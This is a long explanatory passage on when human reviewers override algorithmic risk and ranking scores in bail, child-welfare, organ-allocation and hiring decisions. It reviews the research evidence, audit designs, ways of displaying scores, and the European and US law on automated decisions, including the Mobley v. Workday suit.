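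This affects how to read every other study of overrides. In New York, researchers had to assume which facts a judge might care about for their own sake before they could call her ranking mistaken. Sentencing allows many more such facts than bail does. The Virginia judges deviated systematically and in a direction that the legal tradition supports, though the results don't prove that they were acting on principle in each case.

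Still, when nearly every judge shows mercy to young defendants, that mercy amounts to a rule rather than a case decision. A legislature that agrees with the rule should put it in the parameters, for example by removing age from the score or writing a separate allowance for youth. Otherwise, a young defendant's sentence depends on which judge he gets. If the legislature disagrees, it should say so openly, because judges will keep rejecting recommendations based on a risk score that counts youth against people.

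### The child-abuse hotline

Workers on a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that an algorithm calculates from county records.

For a time, a technical fault gave the algorithm wrong inputs for some families, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The tool had changed workers' decisions overall, but they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong. This was true even for the highest scores, where a worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave a report uninvestigated.

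In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied four years of decisions at the same hotline. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose reports led to an investigation was 9% with the workers deciding, but would have been 20% if the algorithm had decided alone. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what the algorithm couldn't take into account.

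Overrides widened a racial gap in Kentucky and narrowed one in Pennsylvania, but a smaller gap doesn't show that the county investigated the right families. Cheng and colleagues' findings on accuracy were less clear, and neither hotline study shows that workers would find children in danger better than a correctly working algorithm. The contrast with the bail judges may be partly due to differences in what the researchers measured.

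### What might explain the difference

Hotline workers probably had better private information than the bail judges, who mostly read a form. The workers heard the caller's account of what had happened, which the algorithm didn't use. A detailed account of an injured child bears directly on whether to investigate, whereas a missing telephone number barely helps a judge predict whether a defendant will return to court. The recruiter who learns that an applicant changed jobs often because of fixed-term contracts also has information that bears directly on the decision.

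The faults in the algorithm were also easier to see. If a family with a long history of serious reports gets a score of 3, a worker who can look at the records has good reason to suspect an error. She can notice that the score doesn't fit the facts without being better than the algorithm at predicting in general. A judge has no comparable warning when a working algorithm is slightly wrong about a defendant. People may well be better at catching broken scores than at improving sound ones, though De-Arteaga and colleagues studied only one fault in one county.

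Feedback may matter too. The hiring managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study usually didn't work with the people they hired, and judges never find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Hotline workers may hear about the same family again, but they learn little about families who don't come back to the county's attention. None of these studies varied how much feedback people got, so this explanation remains a guess.

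Differing aims could explain some of the rest. Hotline workers who think that county records overstate the danger in Black families may be trying to correct for this. Kentucky judges may have been trying to avoid blame. An organisation would want to encourage the first kind of override and discourage the second.

### Organs placed out of order

Overrides may have the highest stakes in organ transplants. When someone donates a kidney or lung after death, the local procurement organisation, which recovers the organ, is supposed to offer it to matching patients in ranked order. Hospitals may decline an offer on a patient's behalf. An organ is allocated out of order when the organisation skips patients without giving them the chance to accept it.

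The New York Times (2025), in *Organ Transplant System 'in Chaos' as Waiting Lists Are Ignored*, reported that organisations skipped patients on the waiting list in nearly 20% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, about six times the share of a few years earlier. The organisations say they do this to save organs that would otherwise go to waste. An organ deteriorates while hospitals consider it, so after ten refusals in a row, it may make sense to offer it to a hospital that is likely to accept. But the newspaper found that organisations also skipped patients when the organ was in good condition. They have another motive, since a 2020 federal rule bases their grades partly on how many organs are transplanted.

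It is hard to know how many of these decisions were justified, because nobody asked the skipped patients' hospitals whether they would have accepted the organs. If skipping patients saves organs, the share thrown away should fall as skipping becomes more common, and regulators can check that. They can also compare organs allocated out of order with organs of similar quality allocated in order.

When a fifth of cases are exceptions, the organisation making them has in effect changed the ranking. For lungs, the national network responded by giving distance more weight. It could also write a rule for rescuing organs, for example that after a set number of refusals the procurement organisation may go straight to hospitals that have agreed in advance to answer quickly. Patients would then know when they might be skipped, and an organisation that skipped them before that point would have to explain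 why.

### Auditing the overrides

An employer can find out much more easily than a court whether its overrides help, because an extra interview harms nobody. Suppose the employer's algorithm chooses 100 of 1,000 applicants for interview, and recruiters replace 20 of them with other applicants. Normally the employer would interview only the recruiters' 100. To audit the overrides, it interviews all 120, using interviewers who don't know who was removed or added.

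| Applicants | Number | Passed the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the algorithm, removed by recruiters | 20 | 12 |
| Added by recruiters | 20 | 9 |
| Effect of the overrides | | **−3** |

The other 80 applicants are on both lists, so they can't affect the comparison. If 48 of them pass, the algorithm's list contains 60 people who pass and the recruiters' list contains 57. The overrides led to three fewer passes, and the employer had to hold 20 extra interviews to measure this difference.

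A difference of three passes in one round could easily be due to chance. The pass rates are 60% for the algorithm's group and 45% for the recruiters', but with 20 people in each group the true difference could be from about 46 percentage points in the algorithm's favour to 16 in the recruiters'. If the same rates held over five rounds, with 100 people in each group, the range would narrow to about 1 to 29 points in the algorithm's favour. An employer should therefore plan for several rounds and avoid changing the rules after the first.

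The employer learns more from the audit if recruiters write down why they made each swap. Suppose they added 8 people because fixed-term contracts explained their frequent job changes, and 6 passed. They added the other 12 because those candidates seemed motivated, and 3 passed. If later rounds show the same pattern, the employer should add fixed-term contracts to the formula and tell recruiters to stop acting on apparent motivation.

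Recruiters sometimes add people without removing anyone. If the algorithm selects its top 100 and recruiters add 20 more, the fair comparison is with the people it ranked 101st to 120th. Comparing the additions with the top 100 would make the recruiters look bad merely because they selected more people. Angelova and colleagues made the same correction by holding each judge's release rate fixed.

An interview pass is only another opinion, so the employer should also track the people it hires until their supervisors rate them. If management has asked recruiters to pursue another aim, such as a more varied group, it should measure that too. It can then decide whether the aim is worth losing three interview passes.

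Employers that can't afford extra interviews can use the comparison by Hoffman and colleagues, which looks at people whom a manager passed over and later hired. This costs almost nothing, but it covers only people who were still available and whom someone eventually wanted to hire.

### Rules for overriding

None of these studies tested one override rule against another, so the choice depends on indirect evidence and judgement.

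| Rule | What it can do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A written reason | Lets someone check later which reasons were good | Recruiters learn a phrase that always works |
| A second person's approval | Stops overrides based on a passing impression | The second person approves everything, or delays urgent cases |
| A cap on the number | Makes recruiters save overrides for their strongest cases | It blocks good overrides in an unusual round |
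| Feedback to each reviewer | Shows people where their judgement misleads them | Small numbers make luck look like skill |

A written reason takes the least effort of these measures, and an audit depends on it. The form, like the rules for exceptions, should require a fact that someone can verify, so "not a good fit" isn't enough. Kentucky judges needed to give only a few words of explanation to depart from the recommendation, and they departed from it in most cases.

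Organizations need to think more about which overrides require approval. If a recruiter needs a signature to add someone but not to remove someone, she will mostly remove people. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, pretrial officers needed a supervisor's approval to recommend an override to the judge. They still recommended overrides in about 8% of cases, and nearly always asked for jail. The Allegheny workers show that people can resist a bad score even when they need approval. Approval will work best if the approver sees the evidence before learning what the first reviewer wants, and has the time and authority to say no.

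A cap suits an organisation that can't yet tell its good reviewers from its bad ones. Hoffman and colleagues cite theoretical work by Frankel (2017) showing that a firm sometimes does best by limiting the number of exceptions instead of banning them. The invented employer might allow 10 swaps per 100 places, so that recruiters have to choose which doubts to act on. Swaps based on confirmed facts, such as a forged licence or a failed test system, shouldn't count towards the limit. Hoffman and colleagues warn that restricting managers could demoralise them and would hold back those who have useful information, so the cap should be easy to raise if the audits go well.

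Hoffman and colleagues suggest feedback as a remedy. In the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, it helped to tell people how the evidence related to the outcome, but telling them how their predictions turned out made no measurable difference. A recruiter will probably learn little from hearing that two of the five people she added passed. She may learn more from hearing that, across all recruiters and several rounds, only a quarter of the people added for apparent motivation passed. Angelova and colleagues similarly suggest teaching judges which facts outside the algorithm are worth attention.

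The invented employer could sensibly start by requiring a written fact for every override, capping swaps that rest on judgement at 10 and, for the first five rounds, interviewing everyone recruiters remove. Senior management should set these limits because they determine how far recruiters can change the selection. Recruiters should also have a quick way to report suspected scoring errors. If the algorithm has read a blank field as zero for 50 applicants, overriding the one case a recruiter noticed leaves the other 49 with the wrong score.

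## How seeing a score changes a reviewer's judgement

A log of overrides shows only the cases where the reviewer's final decision differed from the algorithm's recommendation. Suppose a recruiter would have rejected an applicant on the file alone, but she sees a high score, reads the file more generously and invites the applicant. The log shows no override, although the score changed her decision. It would also show none for a recruiter who never looked at the score and liked the applicant anyway. To measure a score's influence, researchers have to find out what reviewers would have decided without it, or with a different one.

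### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means deferring too much to an automated system, so that a reviewer misses errors even though she has the information to catch them. Algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described in 2015, means discounting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still predicts better than the available person. But people's attitudes to algorithms vary. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people gave advice more weight when it came from an algorithm than from a person.

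Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), measured a score's influence on a prediction like this:

influence = (final prediction − prediction without the score) / (score − prediction without the score)

Suppose a reviewer would estimate a defendant's risk at 30% on her own, the score is 50%, and she settles on 40%. She has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the score, so its influence is 10 / 20, or 0.5. The influence is 0 if she ignores the score and 1 if she adopts it.

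An influence of 0.5 is too low if the score is much more accurate than the reviewer, and too high if the software has misread the file, so the number alone doesn't show whether she relies on the score too much or too little. Ideally, she would rely on it more when it is right. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024) in which people instead intervened less often on the least accurate recommendations.

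A better algorithm can also make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers describe experiments by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which recruiters seemed to be "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with higher-quality AI.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about many individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If each model misjudges 20 of 100 applicants, with no overlap, they disagree about 40. If reviewers follow whatever score they see, an applicant's chances depend on which model the data scientist happened to choose.

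Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), using 19,545 applications to a selective US university in the 2022 admissions cycle. They built two models by the same method, one trained on a single earlier year of applications and the other on two. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant, the first model ranked the admitted applicant higher about 87% of the time and the second about 88%.

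The models still gave 73.2% of the applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. The second model's extra year of training data also raised the scores of first-generation students, whose parents hadn't been to university, by about half a point on average.

For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. The officers didn't know which model it came from. This let the researchers vary the score without knowingly giving anyone a worse one.

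Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, officers admitted about 4.4% when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The estimated effect was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance.

The score may still have influenced officers' decisions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Because so few of these applicants were admitted, even a small change in percentage points can be a large change in an applicant's chances. Out of 1,000 of them, officers would admit about 40 after seeing the lower score and between 37 and 50 after seeing the higher one. At the top of that range, being scored by the more favorable model raises an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter.

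In the breakdown by size of disagreement, where the first model gave the higher score, the printed signs are the opposite of what the admission rates beside them imply. Going by the rates, the higher score helped applicants when the models were two or three points apart and hurt them when the models were five points apart. We would not expect this pattern if officers simply followed the score, but the score may have had more influence in some cases than the average suggests.

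Lee and colleagues can't say why the average effect was so small. Officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have used it but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, but they would have done so even if officers had ignored it, because the models had learned to predict the officers' own choices. Every group of officers had a score, so the experiment doesn't show whether having one changed admissions at all.

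The score was also only a loose guide for the officers, who had essays and recommendation letters to consider. At the invented employer, by contrast, the software rejects 900 people at the cutoff with no reviewer involved. If two equally accurate models disagree about who belongs in the top 100, the choice of model therefore decides who gets an interview.

### When people copy a biased recommendation

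Recommendations have swayed people much more in some hiring experiments. *BiasLab* (2026) summarises one, apparently *No Thoughts Just AI* by Wilson and colleagues (2025), in which people chose candidates with the help of an AI that favoured particular racial groups. Without the AI, they picked candidates from each group at equal rates, but with it they picked the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. This suggests that people who choose evenly between groups on their own don't always correct a biased AI.

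Several differences could explain the contrast with the admissions officers. The officers were experienced professionals making real decisions with a lot of other information, and they saw a score instead of a recommendation. Their two models' scores also differed in each direction about equally often, whereas the biased AI's recommendations were always skewed the same way. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so the contrast can't safely be attributed to the officers' expertise alone.

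People don't copy every model equally, even when the screen looks the same. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, showed online workers eight short biographies and asked them to pick the four that described people in a given occupation, such as surgeon. Some worked alone, while others saw recommendations from a simple word-count model, a neural network or a random draw.

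Both real models helped. People identified 52–61% of the right biographies on their own, depending on the occupation, and 61–75% with a model's recommendations. The models alone identified 78–89%. But people followed the simple model's wrong recommendations 70–81% of the time, and the neural network's 50–66% of the time. For surgeons, the simple model was 16 percentage points better at recognising men than women, and people who used it had the same gap. People who used the neural network had a gap of 3 points.

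Peng and colleagues suggest that people trusted the simple model's choices more because they found them easier to understand. They didn't test this directly, but it is a useful warning for an employer that prefers a simple model because its staff can check it, since mistakes that look reasonable are harder to catch.

The random recommendations influenced people's decisions, but this didn't show in their average accuracy, which was about the same as that of people working alone. When a recommendation was wrong, people who saw it matched it 56–67% of the time, whereas people working alone made mistakes only about 39–48% of the time. The recommendations were right about half the time, so the effects of good and bad advice roughly cancelled out.

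### Judging first and seeing the score second

Green and Chen tested whether a different display or order of work would help. In March 2019, they asked 1,156 online participants to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 real cases. The researchers scored each prediction with this formula, in which the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

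prediction score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

Someone who predicts a 70% risk of default scores 0.91 (1 − 0.3²) if the borrower defaults and 0.51 (1 − 0.7²) if the borrower repays.

| What participants saw | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| The case alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| The case and the algorithm's score together | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The case first, then the score after making a prediction | **0.782** | **0.813** |
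| The case and the score, then the real outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People did best when they predicted first, then saw the score and could revise their prediction. Even their first predictions, made before they saw the score for that case, were better than those of people who never saw any scores. Part of the benefit therefore seems to have come from learning from the algorithm's scores on earlier cases.

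Telling people the real outcome after each case made their predictions worse. After the first case, many began to predict 0% or 100%, perhaps because an outcome either happens or doesn't. Explaining which facts had raised or lowered the score made no measurable difference, and neither did filling in the algorithm's answer as the default.

Racial differences in the score's influence were also smaller when people made their own prediction before seeing it. Where the algorithm rated a defendant as riskier than people would have on their own, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants if people saw the score from the start. When people predicted first, that difference fell from 0.38 to 0.07. Part of the fall may come from the measurement, since the researchers compared these participants with their own first predictions and everyone else with an average. But a simpler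 measure, how far above or below the algorithm's score people went, also showed a much smaller racial gap when they predicted first.

People didn't learn when to trust the algorithm under any of the arrangements, and they couldn't reliably judge its accuracy or their own. The participants weren't judges or loan officers, and the improvement from judging first was only about 1%. In later laboratory work (2021), the same two researchers found that risk scores can also change how much people care about risk compared with other considerations, an effect that a test of predictions wouldn't detect.

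### Child-protection teams that used the score as a prompt

Child-protection workers have since used scores in randomised trials, with more encouraging results. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a US county where teams of about five people meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. The team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for a randomly selected part of the 4,681 cases. The score predicted whether a child would go into foster care within two years, using records that the workers could already read. Teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

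The teams investigated the same share of families with and without the score, but they chose which families to investigate better when they had it. Children in the cases with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury. Grimon and Mills reported a 29% fall in an earlier abstract, so the exact size is somewhat uncertain. Hospital admissions are still a good measure because the data come from hospital records instead of the workers' own opinions.

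The teams didn't get this result by investigating more of the high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that, with the score available, they paid more attention in their discussions to family structure and to changes in a family's circumstances. A team that doesn't have to piece together a long history has more time to ask whether the latest report is different.

Teams with the score also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, at rates closer to those for other low-scoring children, with no clear increase in harm. Only 4% of the children in the sample were Black, so the finding is tentative. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they had to simulate that comparison because the county couldn't let the algorithm decide.

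Supervisors in Northampton County seem to have followed their score more directly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest risk, and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial gaps widened. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) studied the hotline in Allegheny County and found that gaps between Black and White children narrowed after the county introduced its tool. That study wasn't randomised, and Vaithianathan's group built the tool.

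A useful score can direct action towards the people with the highest scores, as in Northampton, or free reviewers to look at things the algorithm doesn't use. An employer that counts only how often recruiters agree with the score will miss the second benefit.

### Recruiters who looked at the recommendations first

A prompt may also have helped the Danish recruiters at Jobindex. When they start work on a vacancy, software recommends 100 candidates. They can look through the list before searching the database themselves, or skip it. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025 and compared the ratio of women's selection rate to men's, using everyone with an available CV as the pool.

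| Candidates | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|
| The algorithm's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.85 |

Among recruiters who looked at the list, the ratio was 0.79 for the candidates they took from it and 0.88 for those they then found themselves. Seeing a list with few women may have prompted them to search more widely, or the list may have given them the obvious candidates and left more time to find others. The data aren't enough to tell which. Recruiters couldn't see names, photographs or gender on the results page, so they would have had to infer gender from the rest of the CV.

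Recruiters chose when to look at the list, often based on how hard the vacancy seemed and its industry, so the comparison isn't an experiment. Perhaps they looked more often for jobs where it was easier to find women. The algorithm's own top recommendations give slight evidence of this, with a ratio of 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters looked and 0.70 overall. The gap between 0.81 and 0.85 is small enough that such differences could explain it.

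A higher ratio also doesn't mean better candidates. Kaya and Bogers had no data on who got the job, and their pool included people who weren't qualified for the vacancy. Candidates were no less likely to respond positively when the ratio was higher, which is mildly reassuring, but those who are interested may still be unsuitable for the job.

### Choosing when reviewers see the score

Suppose the invented employer leaves the 200 applicants nearest the cutoff to its recruiters. Green and Chen's results suggest asking each recruiter to read a file and record "invite" or "reject" before seeing the score. The recruiter can then change that answer, and the software should keep both versions. Recording the first answer takes a few seconds per file and lets the employer see how often the score changes a decision.

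If the software lists the highest-scoring applicants first, a recruiter knows roughly how each one scored before she opens the file, so the employer should shuffle the 200 files. It should also check that knowing a score is coming doesn't make recruiters rush their first answer.

Asking reviewers to judge before they see the score makes less sense when the score is meant to guide their reading of the file. The child-protection teams used their score during the discussion, and it may have helped because it summarised a history they would otherwise have had to look up. An employer has to decide whether it wants an independent second opinion or a faster way to read the file, because one way of showing the score is unlikely to provide both.

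### Showing a rank, reasons or facts

An exact rank looks more precise than it is. If one model ranks an applicant 98th and an equally accurate model ranks her 140th, the employer shouldn't show recruiters "98th" as if it were a fact about her. A broad band, such as "near the cutoff", better reflects the uncertainty. The employer could also train a second model and flag the files on which the two disagree, since those are the most likely to be worth reading.

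Explaining the scores didn't make people more accurate in Green and Chen's experiment. It may be more useful to tell recruiters, just once, which information the score uses and which it leaves out. The child-protection workers knew what information their algorithm used, and Grimon and Mills think this helped them add what it lacked. Recruiters who know that the software doesn't use the reason for a job change, for example, can look for that reason themselves.

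Software can also point the reviewer to a few facts in the file instead of showing a score. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study software that picks different facts for each case, giving priority to surprising ones. It might highlight an unusual qualification for one applicant and a long gap between jobs for another. The reviewer can check each fact against the file, which she can't do with a score.

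A careful reader also learns from what the software doesn't highlight. If it always highlights long gaps, a file with no highlighted gap probably has no long gap. Guo and Spiess call a reader who makes this inference sophisticated, and one who takes the highlighted facts at face value naive. They show that highlights designed for sophisticated readers can badly mislead naive ones, so they recommend designing for the naive reader.

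In a simulation with about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the error by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also beat showing all 43 facts, because some true facts misled the simulated reader. Guo and Spiess haven't shown that recruiters would react in the same way. Highlighting also gives software a lot of influence over what a busy reader notices, so an employer should test it for bias just as it would test a score.

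### Planting known errors

An employer can check whether its recruiters notice bad scores by planting some. In a training session, it might give them 40 files to review, 10 of which have deliberately wrong scores. Afterwards, it would tell the recruiters which scores were wrong and what in each file could have alerted them. The files should come from past rounds so that a missed error can't make a current applicant miss out on an interview.

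The employer also has to count false alarms, which are correct scores that a recruiter rejects. A recruiter who rejects 8 of the 10 wrong scores but also 24 of the 30 correct ones has rejected 80% of each, so she hasn't distinguished between them. A second recruiter who rejects 6 of the wrong scores (60%) and 3 of the correct ones (10%) is much better at telling them apart.

The evidence for training reviewers with planted errors is mostly indirect. Peng and colleagues found that people can follow random recommendations without any obvious drop in accuracy, and experienced workers in Allegheny County sometimes spotted faulty scores. Neither result shows that this training makes people better at spotting errors. The training also carries a risk, because algorithm aversion starts when people see an algorithm fail. If a quarter of the scores in training are wrong, recruiters may come to distrust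 a tool that is usually right, so the employer should tell them how often real errors occur.

### Randomising what reviewers see

The best way to measure a score's influence is to show it for a random half of the files and hide it for the rest. Suppose the invented employer does this over two rounds with 400 files near the cutoff, and divides them into those with higher and lower scores. It might find:

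| Files | Invited when the score was hidden | Invited when recruiters saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring half | 50% | 60% |
| Lower-scoring half | 30% | 20% |

With the score hidden, recruiters still preferred the higher-scoring applicants by 20 percentage points. Showing the score widened the gap to 40 points, an effect of 20 points. Because each group had only 100 files, the true effect could be anywhere from about 2 to 38 points, and the employer would need more rounds to measure it precisely.

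An employer with two equally accurate models could instead randomly choose which model's score to show, as the university did. Hiding the score measures the effect of having one at all, while switching models measures how much depends on the arbitrary technical choice between them. Only files on which the models disagree help measure the effect of switching, and even with 14,305 of them, the university's results were consistent with a wide range of effects on an applicant's chances.

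Both designs measure how much the score influences recruiters, but not whether it improves their choices. To find that out, the employer also has to compare how invited applicants perform when recruiters saw the score and when they didn't. If the score changes whom recruiters choose but those people do no better, the employer can stop showing it.

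## Who answers for the decision in law and in practice

How much a score influences a reviewer also matters in law. Some rights apply only when software decides alone, and a company that sells the software may be liable if it effectively makes the choice. At the invented employer, managers meet 100 applicants and a cutoff rejects the other 900, so applicants in the same round can have different rights.

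### When European law treats a decision as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

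Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an employer can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a recruiter click "approve" on 900 rejections. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must look at the relevant information. A recruiter who approves 1,000 recommendations in a day would probably fail that test, but a rejected applicant has no way to see how long the recruiter spent.

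It is harder to say who answers for a decision when one company calculates the score and another uses it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a score, and a lender then refused her a loan. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The lender didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, so by that argument neither company would have owed her a full explanation.

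In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed that gap (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court didn't define "strongly", but the German judges who referred the case had said that lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. If a vendor scores the invented employer's applicants and the employer rejects nearly everyone below a cutoff, the vendor could be making Article 22 decisions too. A university whose officers treat a score as a loose guide probably falls outside the ruling.

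In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new wording would also clarify that a company can call automation "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The proposal becomes law only once the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text, so employers should check which wording is in force.

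The UK has already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the general restriction with permission to automate, subject to safeguards. A decision counts as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The organisation must then tell the person about the decision and let them comment, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. A UK employer could therefore use software to reject the 900 without asking for their consent, provided someone is available to deal with those who object.

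All of these rules are about how an organisation reaches the case decision. They contain much less about who chose the target or the weights, although those choices settled the outcome for most of the 900.

### What a rejected person can find out

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in her case (C-203/22) that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be in a form they can understand, so a complicated formula isn't enough. The court suggested that it could help to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court,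 which then weighs the company's interest against the person's.

Explaining a rejection is easy with a simple formula. The invented employer could tell an applicant, "You had 3 on the test, 4 on the form and 3 for experience. The last person invited had a total of 11, so one more point on the test would have put you level." It is much harder when a large language model reads the whole résumé and returns a score of 68 out of 100. The model can write a fluent reason afterwards, but that doesn't establish which facts affected the score. An employer that must explain its rejections should think about this before buying the software, because it can't explain weights that the vendor won't disclose.

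### The EU's duties on vendors and users

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more of the eight steps. It classifies AI for recruitment, university admission, public benefits and credit scoring as "high-risk". A system used for one of these purposes always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, as a tool that scores applicants does, so a vendor can't avoid the label by saying its tool only makes recommendations.

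The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, decide not to follow that output and stop the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system in use and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them. A person harmed by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

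These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The GDPR applies in the meantime. It also covers some tools that the AI Act probably doesn't, such as a formula whose weights people set by hand, because the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

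The duty of oversight may be weaker than it sounds. A lawyer might accept the recruitment tool that Brännström and colleagues examined because recruiters could depart from its ranking, even though doing so was laborious. The Act sets no minimum time for reviewing each file, and being aware of automation bias doesn't by itself prevent it.

### Mobley v. Workday

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so applicants mostly rely on laws against discrimination. The biggest test of those laws is a suit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts its history. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday, and all of them rejected him. He says the rejections often came within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the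 employers.

Mobley mainly argues that the software has a "disparate impact", meaning that it disproportionately rejects people of his race or age, or people with disabilities, whether or not anyone intended it. Workday replies that it doesn't hire anyone. A spokesperson told ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*) that its "customers maintain full control of their hiring process" and that the technology looks only at job qualifications.

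Before the first big ruling, Judge Rita Lin asked both sides whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a service that screened out every applicant from historically Black colleges, according to Epstein Becker Green's *california district court rules that software vendor is subject to title vii*. If the employers don't know what the software does and the vendor isn't an employer, perhaps nobody would be liable. The Court of Justice faced a similar gap in SCHUFA.

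In July 2024 Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. US discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* explains that a company that takes over a job employers traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants, can be liable in its own right. The judge also distinguished Workday from a spreadsheet maker, which takes no part in the decision when an employer uses its product to sort applicants by date of birth and filter out everyone over 40. Mobley alleges that Workday's software, by contrast, recommends some applicants and rejects others.

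In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim as a "collective", a group action that covers only those who opt in. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people had joined, according to a court order of 7 October 2026.

The latest substantive ruling, on 22 June 2026, concerned California law. According to the law firm Duane Morris' summary, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Judge Lin refused to dismiss the California claims because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. She also rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were. If the plaintiffs prove their case, Workday will be liable for its own part in the screening. The judge dismissed a claim about discrimination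 against Asian Americans and a theory that treated Workday as a direct employer only because she had not given the plaintiffs permission to add them.

### What Mobley still has to prove

None of these rulings found that Workday's software discriminates. Judge Lin was deciding whether the claims could go ahead if the plaintiffs' account is true, and Workday disputes much of that account.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the judge to let them represent all the affected applicants in a class action. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that Workday applies the same screening logic for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether it harms a group. They challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job advertisement, Spotlight rates how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch searches past applicants for people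 to suggest.

Workday responded on 10 November, and Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its main points from the court filings. Workday argues that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides which to switch on and how. It also says that for the great majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contain no ages, and declined to say whether the software caused the rejections.

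Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. That makes the case much harder to prove from individual stories, but it doesn't rule out discrimination. Suppose employers reject 90% of older applicants without the tool and 95% with it. The tool has halved their chances of selection, from 10% to 5%, yet almost everyone in both groups would still report a rejection. Settling the question requires comparing selection rates for similar jobs with and without the tool, and testing for age discrimination also requires applicants' ages.

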